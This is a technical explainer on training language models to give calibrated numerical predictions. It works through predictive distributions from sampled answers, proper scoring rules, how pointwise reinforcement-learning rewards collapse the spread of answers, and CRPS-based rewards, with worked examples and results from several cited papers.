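# Training language models to give calibrated numerical predictions by rewarding sets of samples

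## How do a language model's repeated answers form a probability distribution over a number?

Regression is the prediction of a number from other information, such as a program's running time from its source code. Language models can do regression because they can take the input as text and write the number out digit by digit. When the same model is asked for the same number several times, its answers usually differ. Together, the answers form a probability distribution, and its width is a natural measure of the prediction's uncertainty. Whether that measure is reliable depends on how the model was trained. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) proposed the Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR), a training method that rewards the quality of the whole set of answers, whereas earlier methods scored each answer by its own error.

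Most inputs in this line of work are hard to fit into a table with fixed columns. Researchers have predicted the latency and memory use of programs from code, the solubility of molecules from their chemical notation, the efficiency of a computing cluster from its configuration files, and the next value of a time series from earlier values.

### From an input string to a number

*Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 300 million parameters trained to read source code and predict measurements such as peak memory. In one example, the model read two Python solutions to the same exercise. It predicted 5,488 bytes for a solution that compares two arrays element by element, and the measured value was 5,464. For a solution that builds hash tables first, it predicted 10,489.5 bytes, and the measured value was 9,672.

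A language model produces a number in tokens, which are small units of text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input and the tokens already written, and the software picks one. Akhauri and colleagues use separate tokens for signs, exponent and digits. For 72.5, which is 725 × 10⁻¹, the model outputs a plus sign for the number, a minus sign and a 1 for the exponent, and then 7, 2 and 5. The software blocks any token that would break this format, so every output is a valid number.

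Park and colleagues instead start from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that writes ordinary text. A parser g, a fixed piece of code, extracts the prediction p = g(z) from the finished output z. Training penalizes outputs from which the parser cannot extract a prediction.

Prompting alone works poorly on these tasks, at least with 2025 models. Akhauri and colleagues gave GPT-5-Thinking as many solved examples as fit in its context, about 50, and it still ranked programs less accurately than their small trained model did. With no examples, its predictions of peak memory correlated negatively with the true values.

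### Sampling as a predictive distribution

The probability of a number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives probability 0.8 to a first digit of 7, and probability 0.5 to a 2 after that 7, then the number 72 has probability 0.4. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) describes this as a histogram that becomes finer with every token. The first digit picks one of ten wide bins, and the second splits that bin into ten. Three digits separate 1,000 values, although each step has at most ten options. The histogram isn't restricted to a bell curve or any other fixed shape, so it can have two peaks or a long tail.

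A model that writes free text can reach the same number by several routes. It may write "72.5" or "72.50", or reason its way to 72.5 in different words. The probability of a value v is the sum over all outputs that the parser reads as v:

$$P_\theta(v \mid x) = \sum_{z:\, g(z)=v} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$$

Here x is the input, and π_θ(z | x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the output z. The sum gives the model's predictive distribution. The model doesn't output this distribution, and for free text the sum has too many terms to compute. But each complete answer sampled from the model, called a rollout, is one random draw from the distribution, so a histogram of K draws for the same input approximates it.

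Repeated answers follow the model's own distribution only if the sampling settings leave its token probabilities unchanged. Most software has a temperature setting that reshapes these probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a lower one shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, so the answers bunch together. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens unless it is set to 1. Song and Bahri found that plain sampling at a temperature of about 1 best reproduced the true distribution of outcomes, while lower temperatures removed stray values but also lost some of the distribution's real shape. Park and colleagues train with K = 12 rollouts per input, at temperature 1 and top-p 1.

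There is some evidence that the distribution reflects information in the model's internal state, and not only random token choice. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave time series to Llama-2-7B and drew 100 samples of the next value for each. They then trained small networks to predict the statistics of those samples from the model's internal state before it had written any digit. The networks recovered the mean and median closely, and their estimates of the spread correlated strongly with the actual spread of the samples. Much of the information about the spread is therefore present before the model writes the first digit.

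A user needs to turn the samples into a prediction and an uncertainty. Suppose five samples for the running time of a program are 68, 70, 71, 73 and 78 milliseconds. Their mean, 72, is the point prediction, and their standard deviation, about 3.4, is the uncertainty. The mean is the best single answer under squared error, and the median is the best under absolute error. A single sample is generally neither. In *Regression Aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) improved accuracy across datasets and models by estimating the best answer from several samples. Park and colleagues average 32 samples at test time.

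The mean of a model's sampled answers is sensitive to rare, extreme outputs. One wrong token in the exponent can turn 72 into 72,000, and a model can make such an output very unlikely without making it impossible. Song and Bahri found that, with ordinary number tokens, drawing more samples could make the averaged prediction worse because it gave more chances for an extreme value to appear. The median is much less sensitive to such values.

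### Calibration and sharpness

Predictive distributions are calibrated if their probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. About 70% of the outcomes to which a model gives a 70% probability should occur, and about 90% of its 90% intervals should contain the true value. Sharpness is how narrow a distribution is, regardless of the outcome.

Suppose half of a large collection of programs take 10 milliseconds and the other half take 20, and three models predict the times.

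| Model | Prediction for each program | Calibrated? | Sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on 10 ms, 50% on 20 ms | yes | no |
| B | 100% on the correct time | yes | yes |
| C | 100% on 10 ms, for every program | no | yes |

Model A is calibrated but not very useful. Model C is as sharp as B but wrong half the time, and its output gives no sign of this. A forecaster wants B, or the closest thing to it that the available information allows. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) argues that, among calibrated forecasts, one that uses more information must on average be at least as sharp as one that uses less. A forecast that is narrower than its information justifies is overconfident.

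When people act on a model's predictions, a spread that is too narrow or too wide can lead to poor decisions. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) predicts the efficiency of Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines at Google. Simulating a single outcome instead takes between 1 and 18 hours. Engineers tune the scheduler with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that picks its next trial by weighing the predicted result against the uncertainty. The search skips settings worth trying if the spread is too narrow where the model is wrong, and it runs hours of simulation to confirm correct predictions if the spread is too wide where the model is right. A chemist choosing which molecule to synthesise next faces much the same problem. So does a scheduler that reserves memory up to the top of a prediction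 interval, because the job crashes if the top is too low.

### Random outcomes and missing knowledge

Many of these targets have only one true value. A given molecule has one recorded solubility in the dataset, and a given program has one measured peak memory. A distribution over such a target represents the model's uncertainty about its value.

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which no predictor can remove. On Borg, it comes from chance in the scheduling algorithm and from changing user demand. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge. In their work on Borg, Akhauri and colleagues say it arises when the predictor has only some of the information that determines the outcome. *Uncertainty-Aware Performance Prediction for Highly Configurable Software Systems via Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) defines it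 more broadly, as uncertainty from any difference between the prediction model and the true system, so it also includes uncertainty from a shortage of training data.

The law of total variance adds the two up. Write x for everything that bears on the outcome y, and φ(x) for the part that the predictor sees:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \phi(x)) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\big)$$

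The expectation and the outer variance on the right are both taken over all the full states x that give the predictor the same input. The first term is the aleatoric part. The second is the epistemic part in the narrower sense, the uncertainty that comes from information missing from the predictor's input. In the example above, the times of 10 and 20 milliseconds have a variance of 25. If every program switches between the two times from run to run, all 25 belong to the first term. If each program always takes the same time, but the predictor cannot distinguish the fast ones from the slow ones, all 25 belong to the second. Model A's forecast is right in both cases, so nobody could tell from its samples which case applied. Inputs that include more information about x can shrink the second term but not the first. More training on the same inputs shrinks neither term and can only bring the model's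 forecast closer to the right one for those inputs.

Real datasets contain both situations. CodeNet, a collection of programs in many languages with their recorded memory use, omits the inputs on which the programs ran. Akhauri and colleagues point out that this makes memory use on a new problem impossible to predict from the code alone. The spread there is epistemic, and more training on the same columns will not remove it.

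For a target with one true value, calibration is a property of groups of inputs. The perfect prediction for a single program puts all probability on its measured value. A model that cannot reach this should spread its answers so that, across the programs it struggles to tell apart, the measured values fall in each range as often as its answers do. Park and colleagues similarly argue that finite data, an imperfect model and random generation leave a distribution even for a deterministic target, although the ideal end point of training is still a single value.

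Models appear to learn such spreads from data with one label per input. Every input string in the Borg data was unique, so the model never saw two different outcomes for the same input. Its samples still formed two or more clusters where similar inputs had led to different outcomes. Akhauri and colleagues also found a high correlation between the variance of the samples and the squared error of the prediction, which shows that the model is less certain where its errors are larger. The spreads could still have the wrong width, because spreads ten times too narrow everywhere would correlate just as well.

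### Proper scoring rules

To train for the right width one needs a score that is best when the width is right. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set the problem up as a game. A forecaster states a distribution P, the outcome y arrives, and the forecaster pays a penalty S(P, y). If the outcomes really follow a distribution Q, the expected penalty is S(P, Q), the average of S(P, y) over outcomes y drawn from Q. The score is proper if

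$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a strictly proper score, honesty is the unique best policy.

Some simple scores reward a forecaster for overstating its confidence. Let an event have a true probability of 0.7, let p be the forecast probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The absolute error |p − y| has an expected value of 0.42 for the honest forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so the forecaster does better by claiming certainty. The squared error (p − y)², known as the Brier score, has the lowest expected value when the forecast equals the true probability. In this example, its expected value is 0.21 at 0.7, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.30 at 1. For distributions over real numbers, the corresponding score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which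 DAR uses.

A proper score needs only one observed outcome per input, provided the score is averaged over the whole population of inputs and outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that this average is lowest when the forecast for each input equals the true distribution of outcomes given that input. The guarantee is weaker on a finite training set, and even with unlimited data, different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders. A single score also combines calibration and sharpness, so we can't tell from a better score alone which of them improved.

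### Reinforcement learning on sampled numbers

The prediction p exists only after the model has sampled its tokens and the parser has read them, and neither step has a useful derivative. Reinforcement learning gets around this. It needs only a reward R(z), a number that says how good a rollout was, and it raises the probability of rollouts with high reward. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, the sum of π_θ(z | x) R(z) over all outputs z. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of this sum is again an average over rollouts:

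$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives in full. The logarithm on the right is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which the software already has. A few rollouts give an estimate of the average.

Raw rewards make that estimate noisy. If all rewards are negative, as they are when the reward is minus an error, every sampled answer gets pushed down, the good ones merely less. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rollouts for one input with each other. Each rollout gets an advantage, the number that replaces its reward in the gradient:

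$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

Subtracting the mean is called group-mean centring, and dividing by the standard deviation is called standard-deviation normalisation. The normalisation affects what the training optimises. GRPO also clips its updates so that one batch cannot move a token's probability too far.

If the measured time is 70 milliseconds and the reward is minus the squared error, the five earlier rollouts of 68, 70, 71, 73 and 78 milliseconds get rewards of −4, 0, −1, −9 and −64. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reward for numeric prediction. The rollouts' advantages are about 0.48, 0.64, 0.60, 0.27 and −1.98, so the update makes 78 much less likely and the other four more likely, with the largest push for 70. The advantages depend on the group, but the reward is called pointwise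 because each rollout's reward depends only on that rollout and the target. A distribution-level reward starts from a score computed on all five predictions together.

The last ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. GRPO subtracts β times an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. For each token the estimate is

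$$D = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where the two probabilities are those that the reference model and the current model give to the token. D is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The penalty also bears on the spread of the answers, since a model that started with varied answers pays for abandoning all but one. How much it pays depends on β. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04 and sampled 64 rollouts per question for their mathematics model. Park and colleagues set it to 0.001, so in their experiments the width of the distribution depends mostly on the reward.

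## What do standard regression losses teach a model about its uncertainty?

The optimum of a training loss is the output that minimizes the average loss. For some losses this is the true distribution of outcomes, but for others it is a single number, so training on them does not reward a model for keeping any spread in its answers.

Suppose a target is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, and the input doesn't indicate which it will be. The mean is 3, the median is 0 and the variance is 21. The right forecast is a 70/30 split between 0 and 10. This table lists what each standard loss or reward favours, either in place of that split or in addition to it.

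| Loss or reward | Model's output | Optimum | Optimum in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | one number | mean | 3 |
| Absolute error | one number | median | 0 |
| Squared-error reward for each rollout | sampled answers | every answer is the mean | 3 every time |
| Absolute-error reward for each rollout | sampled answers | every answer is the median | 0 every time |
| Cross-entropy on the target string | sampled answers | true distribution | 0 in 70% of answers, 10 in 30% |
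| Classification over fixed bins | a probability for each bin | true share of outcomes in each bin | 70% on the bin with 0, 30% on the bin with 10 |
| Gaussian likelihood | a mean and a standard deviation | true mean and standard deviation | bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 4.6 |
| Pinball loss | one number for each quantile level | true quantiles | 0 for levels below 0.7, 10 for levels above |

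### Squared and absolute error on a single output

A value head is a small network that turns the language model's internal state into one number, so the model writes no digits. Let v be that number and μ the mean of the outcome Y. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-Y)^2\big] = (v-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The variance of the outcome doesn't depend on v, so the best output is μ. In the example, μ is 3, which never occurs as an outcome.

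For absolute error, a small increase in v raises the error for every outcome below v and lowers it by the same amount for every outcome above. The average error is lowest at the median, where these effects balance because half of the probability lies on each side. In the example, the average absolute error for v between 0 and 10 is 0.7v + 0.3(10 − v) = 3 + 0.4v, which is lowest at v = 0. With either loss, the value head gives the same number however often the user asks, and that number doesn't indicate how reliable it is.

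### Why pointwise rewards favour a single answer

A model that samples its answers could keep some spread under reinforcement learning, but a pointwise reward works against it. Let P(v) be the probability that the model answers v, and let r(v) be the average reward for that answer over the possible outcomes. The expected reward is

$$J(P) = \sum_v P(v)\, r(v).$$

The expected reward is a weighted average of the values r(v), so it can't exceed the largest of them. The model therefore does best by putting all its probability on the answer with the highest r(v). If several answers tie, any mixture of them is equally good. This holds for every pointwise reward.

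With a squared-error reward, the cost of spread appears as a separate term. The model samples its answer p without seeing the outcome, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-Y)^2\big] = (\bar p-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

where p̄ is the mean of the model's answers. Training can change only the first two terms, and both are zero only if every answer equals μ. Park and colleagues give this penalty on variation as a reason to look beyond pointwise rewards.

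In the example, a model with the correct 70/30 split has an average squared error of 42, while a model that always answers 3 has 21. The average absolute error is 4.2 for the correct split and 3 for always answering 0. A reward for exact matches also favors always answering 0, which matches the outcome 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the correct split.

In *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the squared-error result for models that choose from a fixed list of numbers. The optimal model puts all probability on the listed number nearest to the mean. If the list holds the star ratings 1 to 5 and the true mean is 3.4, the optimal model always answers 3, which loses the decimal part of the mean as well as the spread of the ratings.

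A KL penalty softens the collapse without making the spread correct. For rewards without normalisation and a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the optimum is

$$P(v) \propto P_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\, e^{r(v)/\beta}.$$

With a squared-error reward, the exponential factor is a bell curve around μ with variance β/2. At β = 0.001 its standard deviation is about 0.02, in whatever units the reward uses. The remaining width depends on β and the reference model, not on the spread of the outcomes.

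### Losses whose optimum includes a spread

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to write the target string. Its usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that string. The loss for a string is the sum of the losses for its tokens. If the outcomes follow a distribution Q, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}\big[-\log P(Y)\big] = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P).$$

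H(Q), the entropy of the true distribution, measures its spread and does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero only when P = Q, so cross-entropy is a strictly proper score over strings. It is also strictly proper over numbers if each number has only one written form in the training data. In the example, a model that gives probability p to the answer 0 has an average loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. In principle, ordinary supervised fine-tuning therefore already trains the model toward the right distribution.

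Classification over fixed bins uses the same loss with one category for each range of values, so its optimum gives each bin its true share of the outcomes. But it doesn't capture where outcomes fall within a bin. With two bins, from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10, the optimum is again 70/30, but a user who represents each bin by its midpoint gets a mean of 4 instead of 3. Someone also has to choose the range in advance, which is awkward when targets run from bytes to gigabytes.

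Finer bins need more data because the model must learn each one separately. Song and Bahri compared a bin-based output with digit-by-digit decoding on real datasets, scoring each by the negative log-likelihood of held-out outcomes (lower is better). The bin-based output did worse on all eleven datasets in their main comparison. On a bicycle-rental dataset, it scored 0.36, while the two digit decoders scored 0.10 and 0.12.

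A Gaussian head outputs a mean m and a standard deviation σ, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the outcome under that bell curve. Up to a constant, the average loss is

$$\log \sigma + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives m = μ and σ² = Var(Y). The fitted curve therefore has the correct mean and variance, but its shape may be wrong. In the example, it peaks at 3, where no outcome falls, and puts about a quarter of its probability below 0. A mixture of several bell curves can have two peaks. Song and Bahri found such mixtures erratic. The mixtures had the best score on some datasets, but on one they scored worse than a digit decoder (7.49 versus 0.12).

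The pinball loss trains a model to output a quantile, the value below which a chosen share τ of outcomes falls. For an output q, the loss is τ(y − q) if the outcome y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. Raising q slightly lowers the loss by τ per unit for each outcome above q and raises it by 1 − τ per unit for each outcome below. These changes cancel when a share τ of the outcomes lies below q, which is where the average loss is lowest. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, and its optimum is the median. A model that outputs quantiles for many values of τ describes the whole distribution. In the example, its 5% quantile is 0 and its 95% quantile is 10, so its 90% interval correctly runs from 0 to 10.

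### Where cross-entropy falls short

Even a perfect distribution gives poor predictions if the decoding method is unsuitable. Standard decoding looks for the most probable string. *TRACT* (2025) describes this as implicitly minimising the rate of inexact answers. In their 2024 work on inference, Lukasik and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a product review's rating with probability 0.3 for one star, 0.3 for three stars and 0.4 for five. The most probable rating is five, but the median, which minimises expected absolute error, is three.

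Regression-aware inference, which averages several samples, reduced the root mean squared error (RMSE) of a small PaLM-2 model from 0.685 to 0.649 on a test of sentence similarity with scores from 0 to 5. The gain was smaller for a larger model, from 0.628 to 0.610. *RELISH* (2026) notes that the method requires more computation for each prediction.

Training with cross-entropy causes another problem, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct string, not on where the rest of the probability goes. The motivation for *SPR-RAFT*, a method for biomedical predictions, is that next-word training does not teach a model that 5.10 is much closer to 5.11 than to 510. This makes no difference at the exact optimum, which is the true distribution. But real models fall short of the optimum, and when the correct answer is 5.10, cross-entropy penalizes probability misplaced on 510 no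 more than probability misplaced on 5.11.

Suppose two models keep the 70/30 ratio between the probabilities of 0 and 10, but one misplaces 1% of its probability on 11 and the other misplaces 1% on 1,000. Both have a cross-entropy 0.01 above the optimum. The first model's mean of 3.1 and standard deviation of 4.6 are close to the true values, while the second model's are 13 and 99. The second model's 90% interval still runs from 0 to 10, so the size of the error depends on how the user summarises the samples. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues prove more generally that, for targets between 0 and N, a model can be within a small KL divergence ε of the truth while the squared error of its mean is at least (N/4)²ε.

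Cross-entropy also weights every token equally. In a four-digit number, an error of one in the first digit changes the value by 1,000, while the same error in the last digit changes it by 1. Both errors add the same loss if the model gave the correct digit the same probability.

Some researchers have tried to fix this one digit at a time, with losses that depend on the distance between the predicted digit and the correct one. *DEL* (2026) analyses two of these losses, NTL and DIST². NTL moves probability from distant digits to nearby ones and finally to the target digit alone. DIST² trains toward a target spread over several digits, so the model keeps an entropy of about 1.0 per digit even when the answer is certain. The formula produces this spread, so it does not measure uncertainty about the outcomes. Digit distances can also mislead, since 199 and 200 differ by 1 although all three of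 their digits differ.

Finite data weaken the guarantee of a proper score. Song and Bahri quantify the effect for a model that learns one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 from N outcomes, writing each number with k binary digits. If the model can represent any distribution over those digits, the average squared gap R between the learned density and the true density f is

$$R \approx \frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy + \frac{2^k}{N}.$$

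The first term is the error from coarse bins, and each additional digit cuts it to a quarter. The second is the noise from having few outcomes per bin, and each additional digit doubles it. With 16,384 outcomes from a bell curve, about five binary digits gave the lowest error. With only 1,024 outcomes and more than nine digits, the digit decoder did better than the formula predicts. Song and Bahri suggest that the network tends to learn smooth distributions and so fits less of the noise.

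Regression is harder than this setting because most inputs come with a single outcome. The lowest possible cross-entropy on such a training set is zero, and a model reaches it by giving each recorded value a probability of 1. A strictly proper loss does not prevent this memorisation. The model learns a useful spread only to the extent that it treats similar inputs alike or training stops before it memorises the labels.

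### Squared error on the mean of the distribution

Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), the method that Lukasik, Meng and colleagues propose, brings numerical distance into training without sampling. It computes the mean of the model's distribution over a list of possible numbers and penalises the squared error of that mean:

$$L_{\mathrm{RAFT}} = \Big(y - \sum_v P(v)\, v\Big)^2.$$

A squared-error reward on each rollout instead averages the squared errors, and this average equals the RAFT loss plus the variance of P. RAFT lacks the variance term, so it doesn't penalize spread. It doesn't reward the right spread either, because every distribution with the correct mean is optimal. For example, always answering 3, the 70/30 split between 0 and 10, and an even split between 0 and 6 all have the same loss. The final spread therefore depends on the starting model and the path of training.

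RAFT improves accuracy. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2 models to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, using 10,000 reviews per product category. For wireless products, the 2-billion-parameter model trained with cross-entropy had an RMSE of 0.70 with standard decoding and 0.67 when they used the mean of its distribution as the prediction. A value head reached 0.51 and RAFT reached 0.47. When they trained from random weights, RAFT did much worse than the value head, which suggests that its advantage comes from reusing what the model learned in pretraining.

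### GenRe²: rewarding the error of the whole number

GenRe², the method in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, applies the pointwise squared-error reward to the complete decoded number. If the target is 100, an answer of 101 gets a much higher reward than an answer of 200, although each differs from the target by one digit. The model is trained first with cross-entropy and then with reinforcement learning, using either GRPO or ReMax. ReMax compares each rollout's reward with the reward for the answer the model produces by picking the most likely token at each step.

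The main experiment covers 100 regression tasks on tabular data. Small networks write each target as eight binary digits and generate 16 rollouts per input during training. The prediction is the mean of 128 samples. Average RMSE on standardised targets fell from 0.533 after cross-entropy training to 0.515 with ReMax and 0.527 with GRPO. NTL, one of the digit-level losses, reached only 0.531.

A second experiment started from the pretrained code model of Akhauri and colleagues. ReMax raised the rank correlation between predictions and measured memory use from 0.935 to 0.967, and for the running time of GPU programs from 0.536 to 0.598. The RMSE for running time barely changed, from 1.095 to 1.094, so ReMax mainly improved the ordering of programs by running time.

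GRPO was less reliable than ReMax. When the models wrote decimal instead of binary digits, GRPO ended up worse than the cross-entropy model it had started from. Removing standard-deviation normalisation from GRPO reduced its RMSE from 0.563 to 0.548, close to ReMax's 0.546.

On a bicycle-rental task, the entropy of the model's output fell by more than half during training, as expected from the collapse argument. Lower entropy alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because a model should also become sharper as it learns more. For stronger evidence, the researchers drew k samples for each input and kept the one closest to the true value. The reinforcement-learning model was better at k = 1, but the cross-entropy model overtook it as k grew. Training had therefore removed some values that were close to the truth.

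The main results report RMSE, explained variance, rank correlation and the Wasserstein-1 distance between the sampled answers and the target, none of which measures calibration. With a single target value, that distance is the average absolute error of one sample, so a model minimises it by always answering the median. In the 70/30 example, it is 4.2 for a model that samples from the correct distribution and 3 for a model that always answers 0. The paper says that reinforcement learning tends to sharpen the distribution too much, and it leaves calibration to future work. The ICML 2026 version, *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, adds distillation, in which the model receives corrective feedback on its own outputs, and also tests the method on scoring model responses.

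### REAL: rewarding the expected score

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, combine the RAFT loss with reinforcement learning for models that grade other models' answers, usually from 1 to 5. The grader first writes out its reasoning c and then gives a score. Instead of sampling the score, REAL reads the probability of each score digit and computes the expected score ŷ. The reward is

$$r = -(\hat y - y)^2 + \lambda \log P(y \mid x, c),$$

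where y is the correct score and λ is a weight, set to 1 by default. Two lines of reasoning that both lead to a most likely score of 5 can have expected scores of 4.99 and 4.70, and the reward distinguishes them.

This reward is a differentiable function of the model's own digit probabilities, so its gradient has two parts. One makes reasoning with a high reward more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The other adjusts the digit probabilities directly.

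For a given line of reasoning, any digit distribution with the right mean minimises the squared error averaged over the possible correct scores. The logarithmic term is cross-entropy, which only the true distribution minimises. With λ above zero, the true distribution is therefore the unique optimum for the score digit, and REAL does not share GenRe²'s collapse there. Training may not get close to this optimum, since Zhang and colleagues multiply the direct update of the digits by 0.01 and train their 7-billion-parameter model for only 200 steps.

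They trained on Feedback Collection, a dataset of about 100,000 graded answers, and tested on four benchmarks. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the reference scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the benchmarks. Standard reinforcement learning here means training with a reward for exact matches.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | Standard reinforcement learning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
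| Mistral2-7B | 63.2 | 64.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.6 | not run | 71.0 |

The fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used TRACT, which applies the RAFT loss to reasoning the model wrote itself. The largest model used RAFT. On Mistral, a plain squared-error reward on the most likely score reached only 63.4, so numerical distance alone does not explain REAL's gain. That gain came on the three benchmarks that differ from the training data. On the one that resembles it, both smaller models scored slightly lower with REAL than with TRACT.

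Zhang and colleagues report correlations, RMSE and mean absolute error for REAL, but no measure of calibration. Averaging the expected score over ten separate lines of reasoning reduced the RMSE only from 0.968 to 0.964. Averaging would have helped more if the expected scores had varied much from one line of reasoning to the next, so most of the remaining uncertainty must lie in the probabilities of the score digits. A user who judged REAL's uncertainty by the spread of repeated expected scores would therefore think the model far more certain than it is.

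## How can several sampled predictions be scored as one distribution?

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a set of sampled predictions with one observed outcome, without needing token probabilities or bins. Lower scores are better. Matheson and Winkler introduced the CRPS in 1976, and according to Waghmare and Ziegel it is the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued quantities. Weather forecasters have much the same problem as someone who samples a language model. They run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions, get a different temperature each time, and later observe a single temperature.

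### Two forms of the same score

Let F(t) be the probability that the model's answer is at most t. Once the outcome y is known, the event "the outcome is at most t" has either happened or not, for every threshold t. The CRPS takes the Brier score of the forecast F(t) for each of these events and adds them up over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le t\}\big)^2\, dt$$

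The symbol 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also give a form that is easier to use with samples:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

Here X and X′ are two independent answers from the model. The error term E|X − y| is the expected distance from an answer to the outcome, and the spread term is half the expected distance between two answers.

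To see that the two forms agree, write the distance between two numbers a and b as the length of the line on which exactly one of the statements "a ≤ t" and "b ≤ t" is true. Averaging over the model's answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y| = \int \big(F + \mathbf{1} - 2F\,\mathbf{1}\big)\,dt, \qquad \mathbb{E}|X-X'| = \int 2F(1-F)\,dt,$$

where F is short for F(t) and **1** for 1{y ≤ t}. Subtracting half of the second integral from the first leaves F² − 2F**1** + **1** under the integral. This equals (F − **1**)², because **1** is its own square.

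If every answer is the same number, the spread term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error of that number. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this allows a direct comparison between a model that gives one number and a model that gives a distribution.

### Why the true distribution scores best

Suppose the outcomes follow a distribution with cumulative probabilities G(t). At each threshold the expected Brier score is (F − G)² + G(1 − G), so

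$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CRPS}(F, Y)\big] = \int (F-G)^2\,dt + \int G(1-G)\,dt.$$

The forecast affects only the first integral, which is zero when F equals G and positive otherwise. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper if the distributions have finite means. The second integral is the score of a perfect forecast. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) shows that it equals half the expected distance between two independent outcomes.

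Take again the target that is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3:

| Forecast | Error term | Spread term | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 70% of answers, 10 in 30% (true) | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0 in 50% of answers, 10 in 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 every time | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 every time | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |

Always answering 0 scores better than the true distribution on the error term alone, but worse once the spread term is subtracted. The even split has a larger spread term than the true distribution, but it still scores worse because its error term exceeds the true distribution's by even more.

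The score changes slowly near its optimum. Let the outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecast be a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of s. The expected CRPS is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1+s^2)}{\pi}} - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

which is 0.564 at the correct width. A forecast half as wide scores 0.610, one twice as wide scores 0.656, and a single repeated number scores 0.798. Halving the width thus costs 8% and doubling it costs 16%, so two models with nearly equal CRPS can differ a good deal in the width of their distributions.

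### The link to pinball loss

The pinball loss scores one quantile at a time, and the CRPS combines all of them. Let q(τ) be the forecast's quantile at level τ, and let ρ_τ be the pinball loss for that level. As *CRPS Learning* (2021) sets out,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(q(\tau), y\big)\, d\tau.$$

A quantile q(τ) below the outcome y has a loss of τ for each unit of distance between them. At a threshold t below y, the levels from 0 to F(t) contribute, because their quantiles are at or below t. Their contributions add up to F(t)²/2. For thresholds above y, the same argument gives (1 − F(t))²/2. Doubling both and integrating over t recovers the integral form of the CRPS.

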